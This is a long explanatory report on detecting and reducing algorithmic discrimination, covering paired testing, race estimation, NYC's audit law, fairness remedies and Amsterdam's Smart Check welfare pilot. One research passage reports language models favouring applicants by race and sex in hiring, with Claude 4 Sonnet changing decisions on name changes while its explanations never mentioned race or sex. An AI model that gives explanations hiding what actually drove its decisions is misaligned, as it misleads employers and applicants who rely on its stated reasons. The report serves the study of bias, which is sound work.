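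Tomar also checked combinations of race and sex. In 70% of the cases where a method narrowed a gap by race or by sex, it worsened at least one result for the combined groups. The same test gave 55% when comparing two runs of an unmodified model, so the methods may not be responsible for much of the 70%. Tomar recommends that auditors publish such baselines beside their results.

### Where the evidence comes from

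An organisation's own records are the best material for such a test, because they include the people it rejected. They can sometimes reveal a fault even without data on which groups people belong to. When the Federal Trade Commission investigated facial recognition at Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, it found that one stored image of a "person of interest" had produced over 900 alerts in five days, in more places than one person could plausibly have visited.

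Outsiders can run paired tests without the company's cooperation. They can also try to obtain its records. ProPublica obtained records for COMPAS, whereas the woman who asked SCHUFA about her credit score got only an outline of the method. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires American mortgage lenders to report data on their lending. Regulators used this data to study racial gaps at credit unions, and applicants later cited that research when they sued Navy Federal Credit Union.

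Regulators can demand documents, and people who sue can request them through the court. But Chien and colleagues found that companies often hand over incomplete or inconsistent information, either because they kept poor records or are withholding something. If a company has kept only some years of data, a test's result can depend on which years. A company's own tests may also be unavailable, as a ruling in a case against the hiring-software company Workday shows. And many people never complain because they don't know software was involved.

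### How to design a paired test

A paired test of a CV screener uses CVs that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as the name. Qualifications, address, job titles and layout all have to stay the same, because otherwise the tester can't tell which difference affected the result.

Testers can give software two CVs that are identical except for the name, but a human recruiter may become suspicious. For recruiters, testers can instead write two equally good CVs and assign the names at random, so that any difference in quality evens out over many pairs. They should also randomise which application goes first.

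A tester needs more pairs to detect a smaller gap. Only pairs in which the two applicants get different answers can show which one the software favours. If a tester submits 1,000 pairs, the software might treat the applicants differently in 100 of them, favouring the man in 60 and the woman in 40. Software that favoured neither sex would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of bias. If 2,000 pairs gave a split of 120 to 80, the evidence would be stronger, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

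Here is roughly how many pairs a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap, if the software treats the two applicants differently in a tenth of all pairs:

| True gap | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 300 |
| 2 percentage points | 2,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 8,000 |

A fixed rule is much easier to expose. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused iTutor of using recruiting software that automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Two applications that differ only in date of birth could reveal such a rule. Language models sometimes give different answers to the same file, so a tester should also submit identical pairs to see how often the answers differ.

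Names are an imperfect sign of race because they also suggest class. Parents with more education tend to choose different names from parents with less, so a test that compares a typically middle-class white name with a typically working-class Black one may detect class bias, racial bias or both. Names can also suggest age, religion and country of birth. Careful testers therefore use many names for each group, ask people beforehand what they assume about someone with each name, and include white and Black names that suggest a similar class.

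Even a perfect paired test can miss indirect discrimination. At Duke Power, a tester would have compared a Black man and a white man who both lacked a diploma. The company would have refused to promote either, so the test would have found no discrimination. Similarly, a tester who keeps the address the same can't discover that the software penalises postcodes where few white people live. Paired tests also use invented applicants, so they don't show how many real people lost out or whether the software chose the best candidates. Answering those questions requires the organisation's records.

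### When nobody recorded race

Asking people is usually the most accurate way to learn their ethnicity, but some will refuse, perhaps because they fear the answer will count against them. In other cases the organisation never asked. When Allstate, an American insurer, settled a case about racially discriminatory premiums, nobody could notify the affected customers because the company lacked data on race. American credit law can prevent lenders from collecting such data.

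Investigators often estimate race instead. The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. An applicant with that name lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is

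*(0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8*

Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so the estimate often depends mainly on the address. It then tends to misclassify Black people in mostly white areas and white people in mostly Black ones. Taking a spouse's surname can also change a person's estimated ethnicity.

Errors in guessing applicants' race can make a gap in approval rates look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 Black applicants and 3,200 of 4,000 white applicants, a true gap of 20 percentage points. An auditor who doesn't know the applicants' race assigns each one to the more likely group. In scenario 1, the lender approves misclassified applicants at the same rate as the rest of their real group. In scenario 2, approval depends mostly on where applicants live.

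| Applicants | Number | Approved, scenario 1 | Approved, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, classed as Black | 700 | 420 | 350 |
| Black, classed as white | 300 | 180 | 250 |
| White, classed as Black | 200 | 160 | 100 |
| White, classed as white | 3,800 | 3,040 | 3,100 |

The auditor would measure a gap of 14 points in the first scenario and 32 in the second. Without more information, the auditor can't tell which is closer to the truth. Asking even a small sample of applicants for their ethnicity would show how often the method is wrong and whether the people it misclassifies get different results.

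### Article 4a and the privacy objection

In Europe, the GDPR makes some kinds of discrimination harder to test for, because it generally prohibits organisations from using data about ethnic origin, health, religion or sexual orientation. The prohibition doesn't cover sex or age, so testing for discrimination on those grounds doesn't face the same obstacle.

The EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, which a 2026 amendment added, makes an exception for finding and correcting bias. Developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary. So may deployers, and developers of other AI systems, if the bias is likely to endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. All of them must meet six conditions:

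- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with measures such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
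- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Some of these conditions could make testing harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties may stop a company from giving the data to an outside auditor, who might have to send a program for the company to run instead. An organisation that deletes the data after fixing one problem will have to collect data again for its next test. The article explicitly creates no duty to test, either for deployers or for developers of lower-risk systems.

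The privacy objection is that a file of people's ethnicity or illnesses can leak, and that an organisation could use it to discriminate. Applicants may also feel unable to refuse an employer's request for this information. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities said that using sensitive data to test for bias should remain strictly necessary and be clearly limited in scope, according to Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation*. The final amendment does require strict necessity, but it covers far more organisations than the AI Act's original exception. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi still lists sensitive data among the areas where the amendment "weakens or complicates safeguards".

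Refusing to record a trait doesn't stop a model from inferring it. Chien and colleagues argue that this "blindness" mainly makes discrimination harder to detect and prove. Estimating ethnicity from names and addresses isn't obviously more private, because the organisation still ends up with sensitive information that nobody agreed to provide, and some of it is wrong. The objection to collecting such data is a good reason to keep it away from the people and models that make decisions, but a much weaker reason not to collect it for testing.

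### New York City's mandatory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants or employees seeking promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

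Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

An impact ratio based on the median score can miss a large disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 50 women score above the median, but the top 20 are all men. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates equal rates, but a recruiter who interviews only the top 20 will interview no women.

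Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and give the group's size and selection or scoring rate. In the department's example of a CV screener, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women. They make up only 17 of the 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could omit it. Omitting it has a statistical justification, because selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. But small groups may then never get a meaningful test unless auditors combine several years of data. The example also excludes 250 people whose sex or race was unknown, about 9% of everyone the tool assessed.

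The law doesn't require auditors to examine age, disability or error rates, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a terrible result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

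Few employers have published audits or notices to candidates. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, and found 18 audits and 13 notices (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). By September 2024, a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies with published audits (Columbia News Service, *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024).

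These numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law doesn't apply to an employer that gives a score the same weight as experience, and outsiders can't check how much weight an employer gives a score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

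The published results look suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. This may be rational for an employer, because the city's fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day, while publishing a bad result could help rejected applicants win a much more expensive lawsuit.

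In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. One caller was told to complain to the employer (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Hoodline (2026) reports that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies that published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

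The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That means little, because most test complaints were misdirected and its review covered only companies that had published something. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, but refused to investigate why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Its approach may be changing under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

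### What investigators need from researchers

Investigators rarely have the complete dataset and single model that fairness researchers often work with. Chien and colleagues examined 15 American lawsuits, settlements and complaints to regulators, and identified five problems that research could help solve, including the missing records and missing group data described above.

Another problem is what counts as proof. Researchers have concentrated on fairness measures and given the four-fifths rule more importance than it has in law. Courts generally want to see that a gap is statistically significant, large enough to matter in practice, and caused by the challenged system. At least six of the 15 cases had ended in settlements by May 2025. Settlements can bring quick changes, but they leave later investigators with fewer rulings on what evidence is enough.

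Discrimination can also pass from one system to another. Rental applicants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, whose tenant-screening score used credit histories. They argued that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to have poor credit because of past disadvantage, and that the score did not properly account for housing vouchers, which help guarantee the rent. SafeRent settled for $2.28 million and agreed to change its scoring. Testing the tenant score alone could have revealed a racial gap, but not how much of it came from the credit score. Investigators still lack good methods for tracing a gap through several companies' software.

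The remaining problem is finding a less discriminatory alternative. Homeowners sued the insurer State Farm, alleging that its software subjected Black policyholders to more scrutiny. They asked whether another way of processing claims would be equally valid and do less harm. Answering that requires building other models and comparing them, which is difficult without the company's data or software.

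## Which technical changes reduce discrimination, and at what cost?

The State Farm homeowners want to know whether a better model was possible. A developer can build one by changing the records the model learns from, the way it is trained, or the step that turns its scores into decisions. Changing the records can remove the cause of a disparity. Changes to training or decisions mostly compensate for that cause, but they can be quicker, and a company can make some of them to software it has bought.

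### Changing the records

If the label is the source of the bias, the best remedy is usually to replace it, as with the hospital algorithm that predicted cost. Ceccon and colleagues advise developers to look for several possible labels and choose the least biased.

If an employer has no better record than its past hiring decisions, it can have new assessors regrade the old applications. It can also drop decisions by managers who seem to have been prejudiced, but this leaves less data. When carefully labelled records of a disadvantaged group are scarce, Ceccon and colleagues recommend using them to test the model rather than to train it.

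Another option is to train the model only on recent records. The Australian Human Rights Commission illustrates this with an imaginary lender that used to treat women much worse than men but is improving. A model trained on the lender's records from 2015 to 2020 rejects too many women. Using newer records reduces the problem, but a model trained only on records from 2019 to 2020 has too little data and makes new mistakes about both men and women.

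Missing outcomes are more expensive to collect. The bank that required ten years of credit history could lend to a random 100 of the 900 people it would normally refuse. In that example, about 90 of them would repay, and the bank would learn that the rule was unnecessary by losing money on the other ten. If the rule had been a good one, the experiment would cost the bank more and leave more borrowers with debts they couldn't pay.

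A developer can also delete proxies. To see whether this is worthwhile, Ceccon and colleagues train a second model to predict people's group from the other inputs. In an income dataset, the model distinguished married from unmarried people almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, and deleting the input most closely tied to marital status greatly reduced the disparity. In an employment dataset, the AUC for race was only 0.68, and deleting the closest proxy made almost no difference.

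### Reweighting

*Reweighting* keeps every record but makes some count more than others in training. The computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed the usual formula:

*weight = share of people in the group × share of people with the label / share of people with both*

The prejudiced managers hired 400 of 1,000 As and 200 of 1,000 Bs. Half of the applicants were Bs, 30% were hired, and 10% of all applicants were Bs who were hired. Each hired B therefore gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 1.5.

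| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hired | 400 | 0.75 | 300 |
| A, not hired | 600 | 1.17 | 700 |
| B, hired | 200 | 1.50 | 300 |
| B, not hired | 800 | 0.88 | 700 |

The weighted records show the same hiring rate for both groups. Before reweighting, the model without the group column scored qualified people 0.76 if they had the A-marker and 0.44 if they had the B-marker. After reweighting, the scores are 0.70 and 0.55. All qualified people now pass the cut-off of 0.5, but an employer who ranks applicants would still see the people with the A-marker first. Some of the gap remains because the formula uses only group and label, so it gives every B whom the managers rejected the same weight, whether or not that person was qualified.

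Reweighting can also create a disparity. Suppose the managers had been fair, and hired only 200 Bs because only 250 were qualified. The table and the weights would be the same. But the new model would give qualified people a score of 0.73 if they had the A-marker and 0.85 if they had the B-marker, even though the managers had hired 80% of the qualified people in both groups. A developer therefore needs some evidence that the labels are biased before reweighting the data.

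Reweighting requires knowing which group each person in the training data belongs to, but not the group of new applicants. Because the final model treats two people with the same inputs alike, reweighting is legally safer than using group membership in each decision. Amsterdam reweighted the data for a model that selected welfare applications to investigate.

### Changing the training

Training normally looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. A developer can add a *fairness constraint*, such as a maximum gap between two groups' selection rates, or a penalty for the gap:

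*total loss = prediction error + λ × gap*

The number λ (lambda) sets how much the gap counts in the loss. Suppose one model gives wrong results for 10% of people and has a gap of 20 percentage points, while another gives wrong results for 11% and has a gap of 5 points. With λ = 0.05, the loss is 0.110 for the first model and 0.1125 for the second, so training selects the first. With λ = 0.2, the losses are 0.14 and 0.12, so it selects the second. Somebody has to choose λ, and there is no technical answer to how many mistakes a smaller gap is worth.

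A related method trains a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when those predictions are accurate. This brings the groups' selection rates closer together, which makes sense if the labels reflect prejudice, but less so if the groups actually differ in the outcome being predicted.

Both methods need group data for training and control over the training process, so a company that only buys software can't use them. They can also be slow to train. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) found that one popular constraint method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

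### Different cut-offs for different groups

The simplest change to the output is to give each group its own threshold. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked out how to choose the thresholds so that the model's error rates match. Their weaker target, *equal opportunity*, requires that people who deserve the good outcome have the same chance of getting it:

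*P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)*

Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 600. This accepts 80% of the good borrowers in group A but only 60% of those in group B, whose scores are less precise. Lowering the threshold for group B to 570 might raise its rate to 80% too, but the lender might then approve 35% of the people in group B who will default, compared with 20% in group A. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because poor predictions then hurt the lender instead of good borrowers in group B, and the lender can improve the predictions by collecting better information.

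The stricter target, *equalized odds*, also requires equal approval rates among people who will default. Different thresholds alone may not achieve this. If the lender can't predict better for group B, it has to predict worse for group A, for example by deciding some of that group's applications by lottery. That helps nobody in group B, and it would be hard to explain to an applicant rejected by the lottery.

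Cruz and Hardt compared adjusting thresholds with the more elaborate methods that researchers have since proposed. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, most of them from US census surveys, using methods that alter the data, methods that alter the training, and ordinary models with no fairness component. They then adjusted only the thresholds of the most accurate model for each task. At every level of disparity in error rates, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as anything else they tried. The methods that altered the data did poorly, and one of them equalised error rates only with a large loss of accuracy.

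Earlier studies had often found the opposite. Cruz and Hardt blame unfair comparisons, in which the newer method started from a better model or had to meet a looser target. Their result covers data in tables, not text or images, and it assumes that equal error rates are the goal and that the labels are correct.

The main obstacle is legal. With the thresholds above, a member of group B who scores 585 gets a loan and a member of group A with the same score does not, purely because of group. That looks like direct discrimination, which British law rarely allows anyone to justify. American scholars disagree about whether remedies that take race into account are disparate treatment, as Chien and colleagues note. The remedy that did best in the tests may therefore be too legally risky for many lenders and employers to use.

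Re-ranking for exposure raises the same issue, but it can leave the average score at the top of the list almost unchanged. In the list of ten job candidates whose scores ran from 0.800 to 0.791, the top five were all As, with an average score of 0.798. Alternating the groups lowers that average to 0.797 if an A goes first and 0.796 if a B does. The drop would be larger if the scores were further apart.

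### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people. One might wrongly refuse 70 women and 30 men, and another 50 of each. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*. It happens partly by chance, because many training methods begin with random numbers or use a random sample of the records. A developer can train many models, keep those that are accurate enough, and choose the one with the smallest disparity. The developer needs data on people's group membership only to compare the models, not to train or run them.

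*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that with some effort a developer can almost certainly improve on its first model. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas proved that a model with equal selection rates and no loss of performance can exist unless the original model is already very good.

The benefits model shows why. A perfect model would flag 500 of 1,000 claims from group A and 200 of 1,000 from group B. Making those numbers equal takes at least 300 mistakes. The office's model already makes 280, so a model with the same accuracy could in theory flag 500 claims from group A and 480 from group B. But that would mean flagging 280 honest people in group B, which nobody should want. The proof shows that a smaller gap is mathematically possible, but a sensible alternative may still not exist. Laufer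 and colleagues warn that such models are not always available or easy to find.

Researchers trained 100 versions of a model that predicts who earns over $50,000, chose the version with the smallest gap in selection rates, and tested it on new data. Its gap was modestly smaller than the average version's, by 4.5 percentage points for a decision tree, 1.7 for logistic regression and about 1 for a random forest, which combines many trees. Performance got slightly worse for logistic regression and slightly better for the random forest. On a small German credit dataset that had almost no gap to begin with, this method did not measurably reduce it.

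The version that looks fairest in a search usually looks that way partly by chance. In these experiments on incomes, it was still the fairest on new data in only 30% to 73% of searches, depending on the method. Developers should therefore check their choice on records they haven't used.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, asked how long a search should last. They retrained models on data about income, employment and mortgages. The best and worst versions often differed by about 20% in disparity but by less than 5% in accuracy. After about 60 models, each further one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent. This is what one would expect, since the chance that the next random model beats all of the previous 60 is 1 in 61. Their method tells a developer to stop when

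*value of the expected reduction in disparity ≤ cost of training one more model*

and gives a statistical guarantee that the developer can show to a court.

Each of these models was trained on only 3,000 records. Lenders may have millions, which would probably make retrained models more alike and leave less to gain from choosing among them. Retraining also doesn't change what a model is trained to predict, so a thousand versions of the hospital algorithm would all have predicted cost.

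*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for outsiders who can't run such a search themselves. They would train as few as seven small models and use a formula to estimate whether a fairer large model is possible. The paper tests this only on artificial data, and the company would still have to give the outsiders a sample of its records.

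### What American lenders do

American lenders have more experience with such searches than almost anyone. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and others who work on these searches. Most searches involved only removing one input at a time and retraining the model. A few lenders trained thousands of candidate models and picked the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best.

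There is no agreed limit on how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce a disparity. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), some institutions accept an alternative model if it performs within the current model's margin of error, or if it beats the model they used before. Others accept almost no loss. One person told Black and colleagues about model builders who treated a change of 0.000001 in the AUC as meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, and asked why a similar loss was unacceptable when it reduced a disparity. The question seems fair, but a lender that accepts both losses will have a worse model than one that accepts only one.

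Fear of disparate treatment also makes the searches less effective. Many lenders keep racial data from the people who build their models, and some don't let them see the test results. An engineer described colleagues who were told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. One institution gives its builders a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can use it, because someone who ran it 150 times could in effect work out the hidden demographic data.

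### Telling a language model not to discriminate

An employer who uses someone else's language model usually can't retrain it, but can instruct it not to consider race or sex. Early studies found that this worked. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether it still works when the request looks more like real hiring.

Karvonen and Marks gave models real CVs from people in information technology and changed only the names, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They tried four instructions, from a short reminder about the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. With a simple request, the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from the careers pages of firms such as Meta and General Motors. With the same instructions, the gap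 between Black and white applicants rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small and reached 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gap was 12 points, and the gaps favoured Black and female applicants.

Meta's description of its culture praises diversity, but the gaps stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted those phrases, which suggests that the phrases don't explain the direction of the gaps. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but also telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

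An employer would not have found the bias by reading the models' explanations either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or sex.

### Editing the model from inside

Karvonen and Marks had more success with changes inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, as it works. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents race, and they found one for sex in the same way. While the model read a CV, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the groups:

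*new activations = old activations − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction*

If texts about white people average 3 along this direction and texts about Black people average 1, the edit sets the value for every CV to 2. It doesn't change the rest of the activations, so the model can still use the applicant's experience and skills.

This cut the gaps in all four open models tested, usually to below 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. On a test of general knowledge, two models lost less than half a point, while the two versions of Gemma 3 lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. In settings that had shown no bias, the share of applicants accepted changed by at most 1.8%.

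The edit requires access to the model's internals, which customers of the commercial models don't have. It also covers only the traits someone has found a direction for. Karvonen and Marks did not test it for disability or age, and most of their requests lacked a detailed job description.

Other tests suggest that instructions are unreliable. Gerszberg and colleagues tried two prompts against gender bias in hiring, and neither consistently did better than the original request. The prompts worked best on pay, where the bias favoured men, but did not eliminate that bias. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), some prompting strategies weakened the link between a model's original biases and its later answers from strong to moderate.

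*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that models can represent the abilities of demographic groups differently even when tests of their answers show no gap. Changing these internal representations changed hiring rates, so the bias can affect hiring decisions when a request is worded differently.

### Removing names

Removing names before the model sees a CV is easy and works with any model, but other details can still reveal an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni group to CVs without names. The models favoured people linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The internal edit reduced this gap too, even though its direction for race came from a separate set of texts.

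Pronouns, languages and memberships can also reveal who someone is, and gendered wording can itself affect the result, as in the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues. An employer could delete more details, but a college or a language may be relevant to the job. It is still worth removing names, because they have no legitimate use in scoring. The employer should then test how the system scores the edited CVs, for example by changing only the college and comparing the scores.

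### Which remedy fits which cause

| Cause | Where to start | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| The label measures the wrong thing | Another label | Someone may have to start recording it |
| Past decisions were prejudiced | New labels, or reweighting | Reweighting does harm if the labels were right |
| Refused applicants have no outcomes | Accept some of them at random | More bad loans or hires |
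| Some people have thin files | Better inputs, such as rent payments | Collecting more personal data |
| A proxy has little to do with the job | Delete it | Other inputs may replace it |
| Similar models differ by chance | Search among them | Computing time, sometimes small gains |
| Nearly equal scores get unequal exposure | Re-rank | May count as direct discrimination |
| A language model reacts to identity | Remove names, edit activations | Leaks, and the need for an open model |

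Group-specific thresholds are missing from the table because they don't address any particular cause. They are most useful when the labels are sound, the law allows them, and nobody can improve the predictions for the disadvantaged group soon enough. They can mislead when the labels are prejudiced. An employer who set thresholds from the old managers' decisions would give both groups an equal chance only among the people those managers had hired, and would count the 300 qualified Bs the managers rejected as correct rejections.

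## Do careful design and human review work in practice?

Researchers mostly test remedies such as reweighting on stored records, but Amsterdam used reweighting in a system that screened real welfare applicants. The city also left out sensitive inputs, consulted outside experts and measured bias before launch, yet it still stopped the project after a short pilot. Organisations usually also have a person review the software's recommendations, but experiments suggest that this reviewer often fails to correct biased ones.

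### What Amsterdam was trying to avoid

The Dutch government used an algorithm to create risk profiles of people who received childcare benefits. Over six years, the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and in 2021 the whole government resigned.

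Rotterdam had a similar problem on a smaller scale. From about 2018 to 2021, the city scored welfare recipients for their risk of fraud and investigated roughly the top 10%. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) describes the model's 315 inputs, which included recipients' age, sex, number of children, the length of their current relationship, and caseworkers' opinions of how well they handled setbacks. Very few concerned anything the person had done. Journalists who tested the model found that young foreign mothers with money problems and poor Dutch got some of the highest scores. The city's own documents showed that the model was little better than random selection at finding fraud.

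Rotterdam responded to criticism by saying that the model only estimated the risk of fraud and did not detect it, according to a parliamentary answer from the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2021). A high score could still lead the city to investigate someone.

### How Smart Check worked

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers in the city read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted software to take over the caseworkers' first check, so that it could investigate fewer people but find mistakes in a larger share of cases. It estimated that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

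The most detailed account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists. The city gave them the model and its code. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back the totals.

Smart Check used a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. The model had 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city excluded sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. The system flagged applications that scored above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy".

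The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that staff could interpret the label differently. Sennay Ghebreab, an Amsterdam researcher whom the city consulted, warns that a model trained on past investigations can learn historical bias.

The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that represents welfare recipients, did not. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. The council persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and leave out age, but in March 2022 it called for the experiment to end. It argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was "disproportionate", since only about 3% of applications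 were fraudulent.

### The first test and the correction

The city then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results came in May 2022, the same month the city published *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), its own guide to such biases.

The table shows how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

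| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with sound applications | 26% | 44% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 40% | 33% |

The city judged the model by the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the *false positive share*, because it wanted to spread pointless investigations evenly across groups. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The third row, the false positive rate, matters more to an applicant who has done nothing wrong, and it was 70% higher for non-Dutch applicants. The false positive share makes the gap look smaller because a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch applications in this data were sound (40%, compared with 53%), so a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. By the measure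 in the last row, Dutch applicants fared worse, since a larger share of the flags on them were mistaken.

The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often.

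To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality, giving more weight to Western applicants whose cases deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases did not. This nearly equalised the false positive shares of the two groups. In the city's internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, claims that the model treated people more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city had not compared applicants with and without children. Lighthouse Reports did, and found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people and that reweighting had widened the gap. Men were about as likely to be wrongly flagged after reweighting as before.

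Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had objected to the correction for a similar reason. In a letter to officials, he pointed out that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. He thought the idea itself was bad and that testing would not fix it.

### The live pilot

The city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications in a 2023 pilot. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation.

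The bias came back in the opposite direction:

| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also failed at its main purpose. It increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.

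It is unclear how well the city could compare the model with the caseworkers during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check, so the city could no longer compare their biases. If Lighthouse Reports is right, nobody knows whether caseworkers would have treated women better in those months.

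Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It shelved the whole project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

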